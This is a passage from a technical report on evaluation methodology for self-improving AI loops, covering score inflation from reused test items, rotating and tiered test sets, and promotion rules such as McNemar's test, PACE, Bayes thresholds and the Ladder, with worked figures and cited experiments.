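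Run noise alone probably doesn't explain this table. An unselected run is as likely to be below the average as above it, but all four runs were at least 1.4 standard deviations above, including one from a plain model that the search had not produced. Someone may have picked out the better runs, or the testing conditions may have changed. The comparison shows that repeating a measurement can reveal an inflated score, but not how much of the inflation came from the search.

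### The dispute in evolutionary computation

Researchers on evolutionary algorithms have studied re-testing mathematically, and their results conflict. Many of their proofs concern the algorithm that Antipov and Doerr studied, which keeps one string of *n* bits and makes one changed copy per round. Antipov and Doerr used the LeadingOnes benchmark, which scores a string by the number of ones before the first zero. Another benchmark, OneMax, uses the total number of ones. As before, *q* is the probability that noise flips one random bit in an evaluation.

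Antipov and colleagues re-scored the parent each round to prevent lock-in. Their algorithm makes many copies per round, and they proved that it solves OneMax even when noise affects a constant share of evaluations. The number of evaluations grows with *n* no faster than it would without noise, as long as the number of copies per round is at least a certain multiple of log *n*. With that many copies, some are very likely to be identical to the parent, so one unlucky score for the parent rarely makes the search lose progress.

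The proof doesn't show that the re-scoring was necessary. Antipov and colleagues obtained the same guarantee for an algorithm that discards the parent every round and keeps the best copy.

With only one copy per round, re-scoring the parent can do a lot of harm. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (Qian, Yu and Zhou, 2013) compares how much noise the algorithm tolerates on OneMax before its expected running time grows faster than any power of the string length *n*. The noise probability can be very close to 1 if the algorithm stores the parent's score, but only of the order of log(*n*)/*n* if it re-scores the parent. For a string of 1,000 bits, that is about 0.7%, up to a constant factor.

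As on LeadingOnes, noise mostly lowers scores, especially near the end of the search. If a string of 1,000 bits has 10 zeros left, a random change is much more likely to spoil one of the 990 correct bits than to fix a zero. When the algorithm re-scores the parent, an unlucky score can let a copy with one fewer correct bit replace it. These losses soon outnumber improvements, and the search stalls before it reaches the best string. If the algorithm stores the parent's score, the parent risks an unlucky score only once, when the algorithm first scores it.

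Antipov and Doerr explain why a stored score does so little harm on LeadingOnes. Their proof, in the simplest case of one changed bit per copy, follows the stored score through three states: correct, too low and too high. From the correct state, the chance of entering either wrong state is at most *q*/*n* per round. The chance of returning is at least (1 − *q*)/*n*. When the score is too high, for example, the algorithm only has to flip the one bit that noise had counted as correct, and then score the copy without noise. Together these bounds mean that the average time between correct states is at most

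**1 + (2q/n) × n/(1 − q) = (1 + q)/(1 − q)**

rounds. For *q* = 1/2 that is three rounds, so a wrong stored score delays the search by a constant factor and never blocks it for good.

Developers can't assume that their own loops will replace a lucky incumbent so easily. In the proof, one specific change always makes a copy truly as good as the parent's false score. Late in training, an incumbent whose score is 5 points too high by luck may have no descendants that are truly 5 points better. The opposite danger, that fresh noise removes good incumbents, doesn't depend on the benchmark's peculiarities in the same way, since the table of survival probabilities showed it for ordinary symmetrical noise.

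Antipov and colleagues also cite results on frozen noise, which changes the scoring function once, before the search begins. Frozen noise is the closest counterpart to item error. Re-evaluating a string doesn't help, because it returns the same wrong value. Simple algorithms that keep the parent unless a copy scores at least as high are inefficient on these problems. The algorithm that always discards its parent is efficient, because it can leave a string whose score the frozen noise has inflated. All these proofs concern bit strings, so it is an open question whether a model-selection loop would benefit from sometimes giving up its incumbent in this way.

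### Noise added on purpose

Item error survives re-testing because the loop can measure a version's score on the fixed items as precisely as it likes. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, proposed to prevent this by adding noise to the answers. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and a set of held-out data. The analyst asks for the score of a version and the algorithm compares two numbers, the version's score on training data that the analyst can see and its score on the held-out data:

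1. The algorithm starts with a threshold *T*, a noise scale σ and a budget *B*. It adds random noise of scale 2σ to the threshold.
2. For each query, it checks whether the two scores differ by more than the noisy threshold plus another random amount, of scale 4σ.
3. If they don't, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If they do, it returns the held-out score plus noise of scale σ, subtracts 1 from the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
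5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the bell curve. The noise makes each answer depend very little on any single held-out item, so an analyst can't easily fit the next version to the quirks of those items.

The budget is essential because fresh noise averages out. With σ at 1 point, the noise in one answer has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. An analyst who asked about the same version 50 times and averaged the answers would reduce that to 0.2 points, and would know the held-out score almost exactly, including its item error. Returning the same noisy answer to repeated queries wouldn't prevent this, because the analyst could rename a variable and submit the same version as a new one. A budget of 20 would limit the analyst to measuring one version to within about 0.3 points,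 with no answers left for any other version whose two scores disagree.

In a promotion loop, the training data would be the items that the maker of the challengers can see, and the held-out data would be the selection set. Thresholdout returns the score on the visible items whenever it roughly agrees with the held-out score, so it would decide most close contests on the visible items. It is well suited to catching a version that has badly overfitted those items, but much less useful for choosing between two checkpoints that differ by 1 or 2 points.

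Its guarantee also requires large tests. The number of held-out items must grow roughly with the square root of the budget, and with the factor ln(*m*/β)/τ², where *m* is the total number of queries, τ the permitted error and β the permitted chance of failure. For 100 queries, an error of 5 points and a 5% chance of failure, that factor alone is about 3,000. A developer with 400 items could still run the algorithm, but the guarantee would not apply.

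## Rotating test sets and adding test tiers

Re-testing the incumbent on the same items doesn't remove item error. The developer has to change the items, and can do so in several ways. The figures below assume 400-item tests and 100 rounds.

| Design | Error it redraws | Items needed | What the developer may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items every round | Run noise and item error | 40,000 | Everything, once the round's decision is final |
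| Cycle of five disjoint sets | Run noise if both versions run again, and item error until a set returns | 2,000 | Overall scores or decisions, but no single items |
| Three tiers before each promotion | Item error between tiers, but not between rounds | 1,200 | Pass or fail for each tier |
| Final set opened once | None, because it only measures the result | 400 | Nothing until the loop has finished |

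A developer can combine these designs, and most published loops have at least a final set.

### New items every round

*CineForge* (2026) describes an agent that turns scripts into long videos and revises its own production rules over three rounds. The researchers reserved 45 scripts for deciding on these revisions, split them into three sets of 15, and opened each set only after fixing that round's candidates. A candidate had to pass a structural check and, if it changed how the agent generated text, images or video, a paired comparison with the incumbent. The reserved scripts never entered the agent's memory.

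The order of these steps is essential because items are new to a challenger only if nobody used them to make that challenger. After the decision, the developer can study the items or train on them, as long as the developer never uses them to decide another promotion.

On 45 other scripts that had no influence on the loop, the average score rose from 4.02 to 4.38 on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers didn't run the same loop with reused scripts, so the rise doesn't show that using new scripts helped.

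Sets of 15 scripts are also very small. *CineForge* includes a guarantee that accepted changes raise the average structural score on new scripts by at least a chosen minimum. Suppose the researchers allow a 5% chance of error, split equally over three rounds with one candidate each. Each candidate's measured gain must then exceed the minimum by 74% of the largest gain possible on a single script. With 400 scripts, that figure would be 14%.

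Generating test items with software can make a large supply practical. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) builds each task from a game, a difficulty level and a random seed, so a new seed gives a new task. However, a version that exploits a quirk of the generator will keep its advantage on every new seed.

False promotions continue even when the test items are new, as the earlier calculations showed. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* that new items remove only one cause, the dependence that arises when later challengers adapt to earlier results on the same items.

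### A direct comparison with a reused set

Hu and Tang tested rotation in one small experiment, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model rewrote its instruction for TREC. They used the same 64 selection items throughout three runs and drew new items every round in three others.

| Result | Reused items | New items every round |
|---|---|---|
| Promotions, all three runs | 16 | 33 |
| Promotions that lowered held-out accuracy | 4 (25%) | 13 (39%) |
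| Promotions that lowered it by at least 1.8 points | 2 (12.5%) | 10 (30%) |
| Average final held-out gain (points) | 21.3 | 14.4 |
| Final selection score minus held-out score (points) | 6.9 | 6.0 |

The runs with new items ended 6.9 points lower, with a standard error of about 1.8. The difference is clear, but the item schedule may not be its only cause, because those runs also had fewer usable rewrites per round (2.3 against 3.1). The schedule probably also changed the examples of mistakes shown to the rewriting model, since they came from the selection set. The difference between 25% and 39% could easily be chance (p = 0.36).

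The last row is surprising, since an incumbent's score on new items should be right on average. With three runs and 64 items, 6.0 points is about two standard errors, so it may be bad luck. Or the log may have kept the score that won the final version its promotion. If so, the new items would have made the comparisons fairer without correcting the log.

### Why less inflation may not give a better model

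Inflation in the incumbent's score blocks both good and bad challengers. Suppose the incumbent's luck puts each challenger 2 points behind on a reused 400-item test. In the inheritance model, where a child loses 20% of its parent's inflation, this happens when the incumbent's score is 10 points too high. Each round, the loop tests one challenger that disagrees with the incumbent on 10% of items and is truly either 2 points better or 2 points worse.

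| Challengers that are better | Average true change per round, new items (points) | Average true change per round, reused items (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| 50% | +0.79 | +0.49 |

With new items, a better challenger wins 90% of the time and a worse one 10%. Challengers are at a disadvantage on reused items, which lowers these chances to 50% and 0.6%. If only one challenger in ten is better, keeping out the worse ones matters more than letting in the better ones. In this example, using new items leads to a better model than reusing old ones only when more than about 20% of challengers are improvements.

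In an earlier run of the setting where Hu and Tang compared the two schedules, about 20% of later rewrites improved on the incumbent, but the average rewrite was 6.5 points worse. The example therefore can't predict the result of their experiment, though it does show how a loop with fairer tests could end with a worse prompt.

Sun and colleagues have evidence from trained models, although these are small forest-cover classifiers, not language models. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to the classifier's design. The loop trained the resulting candidates and promoted the best one if it beat the incumbent on a reused evaluation set. Increasing the number of evaluation items from 2,000 to 10,000 reduced the overstatement of the final gain from 0.43 to 0.15 points. The real gain was almost the same, at 7.04 and 7.19 points.

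Over 30 runs with each set size, the loop also made nearly as many false promotions with the larger set (71 of about 426) as with the smaller one (75 of about 390). Sun and colleagues count a promotion as false if the new model is no better on 50,000 held-out items. This count includes changes that did almost no damage, so it is a poor measure of how much a loop has lost.

### When a cycle brings old luck back

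A developer with a limited supply of test items can divide them into disjoint sets, use the sets in turn, and then start again. This works if, by the time a set is reused, the incumbent has lost most of the luck it inherited from an earlier winner.

Suppose each accepted change redraws a share *r* of the item results and leaves the others as they were. After *k* accepted changes on other sets, the share of the luck that remains on the old set is

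**(1 − r)ᵏ**

With *r* = 20%, about 41% remains after four accepted changes and 11% after ten. These figures come from the simple inheritance model, not from measurements of real checkpoints.

The table uses the same model to show how much inflation can build up in a cycle. It assumes that all versions are equally good, each set has 400 items, and the loop moves to the next set after every promotion.

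| Sets in the cycle | Accepted changes before a set returns | Luck remaining | Inflation when the set returns (points) | Inflation after the next promotion on it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 80% | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 41% | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 11 | 10 | 11% | 0.1 | 1.3 |

In this model, inflation on a single reused set reaches about 12 points after 100 challengers and continues to rise. Even two sets would keep it below 5 points.

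The result depends heavily on *r*. At 50% accuracy, the 3 to 20% disagreement in Hu and Tang's experiments corresponds to redrawing 6 to 40% of results, which would leave 78% to 13% of the luck after four accepted changes. Some luck may never fade if certain items suit every descendant of the same base model.

A cycle can fail in other ways too:

- **The loop stops promoting.** Rejected challengers don't change the incumbent, so its luck doesn't fade. If five sets change every round and only one challenger in 20 wins, an incumbent still has about 96% of its luck on a set when that set returns. The developer should therefore count accepted changes, not rounds, before reusing a set.
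- **The developer carries a score from one set to the next.** Sets differ in difficulty. If their difficulty has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the easiest of five is about 2.9 points easier than average. A version promoted on that set would keep a 2.9-point advantage over challengers tested on the others. Both versions have to take the test on the current set.
- **The sets are too small.** With 2,000 items in one set, a challenger that is truly 1 point worse beats an incumbent without inflation 8% of the time. With 400 items, it wins 26% of the time.

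The last problem makes it hard to choose between one large set and several small ones. In the inheritance model, reusing one set of 2,000 items produces about 5.5 points of inflation after 100 challengers, far more than a cycle of five sets, but each comparison has less than half as much noise as in the cycle. A developer who already has a separate held-out set doesn't need the cycle to get an unbiased final score. The remaining reason to use the cycle is to reduce lock-in, which matters only if good challengers are still arriving.

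When evaluations are limited, a small validation set can work better than a large one, even if items are plentiful. *RoboPhD* (2026) reports that a budget of 1,500 evaluations let GEPA explore about seven candidates with a 200-item validation set and about 13 with a 100-item set. The smaller set gave better test scores in all eight paired comparisons. Exploring more candidates apparently made up for the noisier selection, as in Hu and Tang's GEPA experiments.

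### How much independent tiers help

Suppose a challenger that is no better than the incumbent passes a test by luck 20% of the time. If it has to pass three tests with independent errors, its chance of passing all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If all three tests have exactly the same error, a challenger that passes one passes them all, so the chance is still 20%.

Real tiers are usually somewhere between these extremes. For normally distributed errors, the chance of passing all three depends on the correlation between them:

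| Correlation between the tiers' errors | False challengers that pass all three |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 10% |
| 1 | 20% |

False passes are thus six times as common with a correlation of 0.5 as with independent tiers. Even independent tiers don't prevent false promotions over a long run, because there is still a 55% chance that at least one of 100 false challengers is promoted. Tiers also reject good challengers. A challenger that passes each test 80% of the time passes three independent tests only 51% of the time.

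Reusing test items is the most obvious source of shared error. In *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026), agents improved the control of a simulated robot over 15 rounds. The loop tested each revision on 22 tasks, with the same five starting positions for each, then combined the successful revisions and tested the combination on those positions again. The second test can reveal revisions that interfere with each other, but a revision that happens to suit the five positions has the same advantage in both tests. The researchers tested the saved systems on ten other starting positions per task only after all 15 rounds.

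Disjoint random samples from one benchmark solve this problem, but they share its graders and answer formats, so a grading fault like the one in the spreadsheet benchmark gives the same unfair advantage in every tier. A useful extra tier has a different grader, a different answer format or tasks from a different source.

The loop in *Veritas* (2026) uses more varied tests. It edits software that writes graders for agent tasks, and it accepts an edit only if average agreement with the official labels rises, agreement falls on none of four benchmarks, and regression checks pass. If the benchmarks' errors were independent and ties never happened, an edit with no real effect would meet the benchmark conditions one time in 16. One such edit per round would still lead to two false promotions, on average, in the 32 rounds. Ties weaken the rule, because an edit that changes nothing on three benchmarks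 needs luck only on the fourth. They are also likely, since one benchmark had only 19 validation tasks.

Tiers can save evaluations if the later ones test only the few challengers that passed the earlier ones. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), agents in parallel sessions write programs for simulated tasks, and only each session's selected program receives additional validation before it can replace the retained one. The additional runs can correct the first choice only if they use new episodes and the final decision excludes the first-stage score. The simplest rule of this kind is select-then-confirm, which chooses on one half of the items and confirms on the other.

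### Separate evolution, validation and test sets

*OmniHarness-RSI* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that improves the software frozen models use to answer multiple-choice questions about videos with sound. The researchers followed a common arrangement, dividing each of three benchmarks into disjoint evolution, validation and test sets in a ratio of about 40:10:50.

The agent that edits the software sees complete records of attempts on the evolution questions and can try changes on those questions. Each round it submits one challenger, which replaces the incumbent if its lead in correct validation answers exceeds a fixed threshold. The validation questions are the same every round. The test questions don't influence the edits or the promotions.

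Ma and colleagues compared a general search method with one that first diagnoses which kind of perception failed. These are the gains in points:

| Agent and search method | WorldSense, validation | WorldSense, test | Daily-Omni, validation | Daily-Omni, test | OmniVideoBench, validation | OmniVideoBench, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One perception model, general search | 0.7 | −1.6 | 2.8 | −4.1 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
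| Several perception models, general search | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Several perception models, guided search | 5.3 | 8.9 | 6.5 | 8.1 | 7.4 | 6.2 |

The six runs with general search gained an average of 2.2 points on validation questions but only 0.25 on test questions. One would expect this gap when promotions are among versions of similar quality. The validation sets were also small. The published percentages fit sets of 301, 108 and 81 questions, so the 2.8-point gain on Daily-Omni amounts to three questions. But accuracy on its much larger test set fell by 4.1 points.

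With guided search, the average test gain (7.7 points) was larger than the average validation gain (6.4), so selection luck can't explain the improvement. The loop reused its validation questions in these runs too. Reuse does little harm to the final choice when the real improvements are large compared with the noise.

A test on another benchmark supports this conclusion. When Ma and colleagues tested the version evolved on WorldSense against OmniVideoBench without further changes, it gained 12.1 points, compared with 6.2 for the version evolved on OmniVideoBench itself. Luck on WorldSense questions couldn't have helped there, although all three benchmarks share the multiple-choice format.

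Ma and colleagues also scored ten successive checkpoints of the software on the WorldSense test questions. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 63.1% at the seventh checkpoint, which the validation rule had selected, and then stayed between 62.4% and 62.8%. Plotting such a curve is harmless unless a developer uses it to decide when to stop or which run to keep, because the test set then becomes another selection set.

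### Keeping a final set clean

A set hidden from the process that generates challengers is not a final test set if its scores help choose the winner. *Strategist* (2026) divides a development pool into training, validation and hidden sets, usually of 100 items each. The model that proposes new strategies receives full records from the training set, only overall scores from the validation set, and nothing from the hidden set. But the validation and hidden scores together determine the final winner, so its scores on both sets tend to be inflated. With ten equally good strategies at 50% accuracy and independent errors, choosing the best on 200 items would inflate the winner's score by about 5.4 points on average. Only a separate test set of about 200 items, not used for selection, gives an uninflated score.

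*AIRA_2* (2026) makes the same separation for agents that do machine-learning research. It uses one set to guide the search, another to choose the winner after the search ends, and a third to measure the winner's performance. Because the second set is used only at the end, its item error can't affect earlier promotions, but the final choice can't recover a good version that the search has already discarded.

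When data sources overlap, test examples can also end up in the training or validation data without anybody noticing. In one dataset used in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), the official splits were disjoint, but 26.7% of the test galaxies also appeared in the original training or validation data because the underlying sources overlapped. The researchers checked for duplicates and found that leaving those galaxies out did not meaningfully change the results.

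*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes automated checks for less obvious leaks. Before a run, scripts search the loop's starting files for held-out identifiers, names of winning methods, tuned parameter values, code that could rebuild the held-out split, and precise numbers from answer keys. Similar checks would be useful whenever a test set is brought back into use, since notes and logs from earlier rounds may contain its answers.

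For trained checkpoints, the most serious leak is of test items into the training data. A checkpoint trained on a test set may memorize the answers, and its advantage on that set can then grow with further training instead of fading. The developer has to retire such a set permanently, so a developer who plans to move old test items into training needs a steady supply of new ones.

Of these loops, *VACE* (2026) is the closest to checkpoint selection. It alternates between training a model's weights by reinforcement learning and revising the software around the model. It reuses one validation set to accept or reject the software revisions, which the researchers warn can introduce selection effects. They didn't compare this with using a rotated set, so the case for rotating sets between trained checkpoints rests on inference from prompt experiments and simple models.

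## Setting the rule for replacing the current checkpoint

New items and extra tiers give a developer better evidence about a challenger, but the developer still has to decide how large a lead justifies a promotion. A stricter rule keeps out more lucky challengers but also rejects more that are really better.

### One comparison, several rules

Suppose the incumbent passes 206 of 400 items and a challenger passes 218 of the same items, a lead of 3.0 percentage points. Their results differ on 40 items. The challenger alone passes 26 of these, and the incumbent alone passes the other 14.

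The simplest rule, which researchers call the greedy rule, promotes any challenger with a higher score, so it promotes this one. A fixed-margin rule requires the challenger to lead by a minimum amount. This challenger wins with a margin of 2 points but not with a margin of 4.

McNemar's test uses only the 40 disagreements. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of 26 or more heads in 40 tosses is 4.0%, below the usual 5% limit, so the challenger replaces the incumbent. With 25 wins and 15 losses, the chance would be 7.7%, and the incumbent would stay.

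Select-then-confirm would use one half of the 400 items to choose the challenger and the other half to confirm that it beats the incumbent. If the disagreements split 15 to 5 in the challenger's favor on the first half and 11 to 9 on the second, the challenger passes. Luck on the first half doesn't affect the confirmation score, but that score comes from only 200 items, and any lead is enough to pass. With 20 disagreements in the second half, a challenger no better than the incumbent still passes the confirmation 41% of the time.

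### A bet on each disagreement

All these rules fix the number of items in advance. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a sequential test, which can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It works like a series of bets:

1. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and goes through the items one at a time, skipping those on which both versions pass or both fail.
2. At each disagreement, it bets half its current wealth on the challenger. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.
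3. If the wealth reaches 20, the challenger is promoted at once. If the items run out first, the incumbent stays.

With no losses, a promotion takes eight wins, because 1.5⁷ is only 17.1 and 1.5⁸ is 25.6. Each loss takes nearly two more wins to make up, so a promotion always requires at least eight more wins than losses.

The threshold of 20 comes from the permitted error rate of 5%. For two equally good versions, the average multiplier is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1, so the bets are fair and the expected wealth stays at 1 however long the test runs. If the test stops when the wealth reaches 20, and this happens with probability *P*, those cases contribute at least 20*P* to the expected wealth, so *P* can't be more than 1/20. If the challenger is worse than the incumbent, the bets are unfavorable and the chance of reaching 20 is lower still. This bound, called Ville's inequality, holds even though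 the test checks the wealth after every item.

In the example, 26 wins and 14 losses leave a wealth of 1.5²⁶ × 0.5¹⁴, or 2.3. Promotion requires a wealth of 20, which takes 28 wins after 40 disagreements. PACE therefore rejects a challenger that McNemar's test promotes, unless most of the wins came early.

The next table gives the chance of promotion for a single challenger on fresh items, again with 40 disagreements in 400. Select-then-confirm here requires a lead in both halves. Ties count as rejections, so the first row is slightly lower than in the earlier calculations, which ignored ties.

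| Rule | Truly 1 point worse | Equally good | Truly 2 points better | Truly 4 points better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 21% | 44% | 87% | 99% |
| Margin of 2 points | 4% | 13% | 57% | 94% |
| Select-then-confirm | 6% | 17% | 57% | 91% |
| McNemar's test at 5% | 1% | 4% | 32% | 81% |
| PACE | 1% | 4% | 23% | 68% |

PACE detects fewer real improvements than McNemar's test at about the same rate of false promotions, but it can stop early when the improvement is large. Neither test is much use for detecting an improvement of 2 points on 400 items.

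### A threshold based on earlier gains

The 5% limit is a convention and takes no account of how good the challengers usually are. A Bayes threshold does. Suppose earlier experiments show that the true effects of new challengers have an average of μ and a standard deviation of *s*, and that the measured gain has a standard error of *e*. Under the same assumptions as the formula for one round, the best estimate of the true gain behind a measured gain *m* is

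**μ + h²(m − μ), where h² = s²/(s² + e²)**

The estimate is positive, and a promotion worthwhile on average, when

**m > −μe²/s²**

In the 400-item example, *e*² is about 2.5 squared points. If the typical challenger is 1 point worse than the incumbent and *s* is also 1 point, the threshold is 1 × 2.5/1, or 2.5 points. The challenger with a measured gain of 3.0 points passes, but its estimated true gain is only 0.14 points. If *s* were 2 points, the threshold would fall to 0.6 points, because large improvements would be more common. The greedy rule is right only when μ is zero, because the threshold is then zero.

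Hu and Tang estimated μ and *s* from pilot runs by scoring every rewritten prompt on a large held-out set. For one model on TREC, later rewrites had a μ of −9.4 points and an *s* of 7.1. If the variance of the difference on a single item is 0.1, which is typical of their runs, the threshold is about 11.7 points with 16 selection items and 0.7 points with 256. For the first rewrite of the one-sentence prompt, μ was +5.6, so the threshold is negative and the formula would accept a small measured loss. Hu and Tang's rule prevents this by also requiring a positive measured gain, and it uses a longer formula that accounts for the error the challengers share.

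The threshold maximizes the expected gain of one decision and is chosen without accounting for how a promotion affects later rounds. It also depends on a good pilot. In replays of single decisions, the rule still worked fairly well with a pilot on the same task but a different model. With a pilot from a different task, it did no better than McNemar's test.

### Comparing with the best past score

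The rules so far compare a challenger with the current incumbent. Two published methods instead use the best score in the loop's history. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents one designed for machine-learning competitions, where participants submit many versions and can use each published score to design the next.

The Ladder reports a new best score only if it beats the last reported score by more than a set margin, and it rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of 2 points, the Ladder would report the incumbent's 51.5% in the example as 52%. The challenger's 54.5% is more than 2 points above that, so the Ladder would report 54%. If the challenger had scored 53.5%, the Ladder would have repeated 52%.

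This protects the score because participants learn little from each submission. With a margin of 5 points, the announced score can rise only about 20 times between 0 and 100%, and every other submission returns a number the participants already know. Few histories of feedback are therefore possible, which lets Blum and Hardt bound the chance that the test items are misleading for any version that could arise in any of them. The guaranteed error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, a participant who exploits the scores can make the error grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

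The guarantee is that, with high probability, the announced score stays close to the true performance of the best version submitted so far. It doesn't cover the scores of other versions or ensure that the loop promotes every version that is truly better. It also requires a very large test, with about 40,000 items needed to keep the error within 10 points with 95% probability, given a 5-point margin and 100 submissions. Real loops should do much better than this worst case. On submissions from a real competition with little overfitting, the Ladder's ranking did not differ significantly from the ordinary one.

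A developer who applies a 2-point margin follows the Ladder's promotion rule, but loses its guarantee by also reading the exact scores of rejected challengers. Running loops in parallel also weakens the guarantee. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Several agents that share results from the same test would presumably count as several accounts.

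Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, allow a challenger to score slightly below the best past score. Their loop improves the software around frozen models. Before it starts, they test the unchanged software several times and take the spread of its scores as a tolerance, δ. A challenger must then satisfy

**score ≥ S\* − δ**

where *S*\* is the highest score of any version that has held the incumbent's place. On Terminal-Bench, δ was 3 passes in 178 attempts, or 1.7 points. The challenger must also justify its cost. A gain above δ permits some extra computing, while a smaller gain or a small loss is acceptable only if the change has some other merit, such as lower cost or a new kind of component.

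Measuring the tolerance from the best score, *S*\*, prevents a slow decline. If each promoted checkpoint could score 1.7 points below the one it replaced, ten promotions could lower the score by 17 points. With *S*\* as the reference, the incumbent's recorded score never falls more than 1.7 points below the best.

But *S*\* never goes down, so any luck in it is permanent. Suppose *S*\* is 4 points above the true performance of the version that set it, and each score has independent run noise of 2 points. An equally good challenger would need at least 2.3 points of luck to pass, which happens 13% of the time. A challenger that is truly 2 points better passes 44% of the time. Without the tolerance δ, these chances would be 2% and 16%, so δ reduces lock-in but doesn't remove it. In round 8 of the Terminal-Bench run, the loop rejected a change that reduced cost by 14% because it scored 2.8 points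 lower. With this much run noise, two equally good versions would often differ by that amount. A simple improvement would be to retest the version that set *S*\* and use the new score as the reference.

Xia and colleagues compared loops with and without their acceptance rules on legal and office tasks. Without the rules, the score on the selection tasks was higher (91.5 against 90.5), but the average on three other benchmarks was lower (41.0 against 43.6), and the final software used about 50% more tokens. This supports the rules as a group but doesn't show how much the tolerance contributed, because removing the rules also removed the cost limits.

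### What PACE achieved in its own tests

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models with editable prompts, mostly on GSM8K. Each round produced one edit, which the loop evaluated on 40 reused items. Another 120 items were used only to label the promotions afterwards. A promotion counted as false if accuracy on those 120 items did not rise.

In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large real improvement. The results are averages over five runs.

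| Model | Rule | Promotions per run | False promotions | Held-out gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Any higher score | 3.4 | 42% | 57 |
| 1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 |
| 3B | Any higher score | 3.0 | 30% | 54 |
| 3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 |

PACE made the one important promotion in every run and no others. For the larger model, its gain also varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 4 points against 30 for the greedy rule. ZayxShawn does not claim a higher average gain, since a 20-point difference is within the noise of five runs. PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early. A paired test with a fixed number of items made the same promotions and gained as much.

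In the second experiment, no large improvement was available, and the model sampled its answers at random. Over three runs with each of three models, the greedy rule made 13 to 21 promotions per run, and 72 to 100% of them were false. PACE made fewer than one promotion per run. The smallest model lost 4.9 points under the greedy rule, with a standard deviation of 3.0 between runs. The largest lost nothing, even though all its promotions were false.

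The false-promotion rate includes edits with no effect, as in Sun and colleagues' experiment, so it can make the greedy rule look more harmful than it is. It may also include useful edits, because 120 items are too few to detect a small gain. If two prompts disagree on 10% of items, an edit that is truly 1 point better will show no gain more than a third of the time.

The experiments also provide little evidence about ordinary improvements. PACE needs a lead of at least eight items, a fifth of a 40-item set, so it could hardly miss a gain of 57 points but would almost never promote one of 5. In a variant with a milder harmful instruction, the available gain was about 18 points. PACE achieved 14 of them on average, while the greedy rule achieved all 18 but made some false promotions. ZayxShawn accepts this limitation and advises against PACE where real gains are tiny and missing one is worse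 than promoting a useless change.

### What the 5% limit covers

PACE limits the chance of a false promotion for one fixed challenger on fresh evidence, but not the number of false promotions over a whole run. If each of 100 useless challengers has at most a 5% chance of promotion, a run can have up to five false promotions on average. ZayxShawn states this limitation and treats the effect of reusing items as a question for experiments.

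Two common practices break the assumption of fair bets. One is to pick the best of four challengers and then apply the test to the same items, which favors a challenger that was lucky on them. The other is to have an agent write the challenger after studying its parent's mistakes on those items. In both cases, an equally good challenger may win more than half of the disagreements. McNemar's test has the same problem.

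Reusing the same items can also make the tests too strict. In the earlier example, the incumbent's lucky score on a reused 400-item set put every challenger 2 points behind. For a challenger that is truly 2 points better, the chance of promotion then falls from 87% to 44% under the greedy rule, from 32% to 4% under McNemar's test, and from 23% to 4% under PACE. The drop is proportionally larger for the two stricter rules.

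### Why better decisions did not produce better runs

Hu and Tang compared the rules in two ways. The first was their replay of single decisions on fresh items, where they also tested the other rules. The table shows the average change in held-out accuracy per decision, in points.

| Rule | 16 items | 64 items | 128 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | −0.47 | +0.24 | +0.50 |
| PACE | +0.02 | +0.25 | +0.43 |
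| McNemar's test at 5% | +0.06 | +0.34 | +0.49 |
| Select-then-confirm | +0.06 | +0.35 | +0.55 |
| Prior-based rule | +0.28 | +0.52 | +0.66 |
| Always choosing correctly | +1.40 | +1.48 | +1.61 |

With 16 items, every alternative avoided the loss from the greedy rule, mainly by promoting less often. With 128 items, the rules were nearly equal. The prior-based rule has the highest averages, but they leave out one of the seven settings, which had no separate pilot. On the other six, it beat the greedy rule by 0.77 points with 16 items and by 0.08 with 128.

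The pre-registered study then tested three of the alternatives in whole runs with reused items. These are the results with 16 items and eight runs per setting.

| Rule | 1.5B, TREC | 1.5B, Banking77 | 7B, TREC | 1.5B, GSM8K | Promotions, all 32 runs | Promotions that lowered held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 13.7 | −0.6 | 14.0 | 1.5 | 69 | 19 |
| Select-then-confirm | 15.8 | −2.3 | 7.6 | 1.1 | 31 | 5 |
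| Prior-based rule | 12.4 | 0.5 | 11.5 | −4.3 | 50 | 15 |
| McNemar's test at 5% | 6.3 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 3 | 0 |

The first four columns of figures are final held-out gains in points. Averaged over the four settings, the prior-based rule ended 2.1 points below the greedy rule (p = 0.06), and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below it (p = 0.19). Neither pooled difference is statistically significant, although each rule was significantly worse in one setting. For the prior-based rule, the 95% interval runs from −4.3 to +0.1 points, so any average benefit is probably very small.

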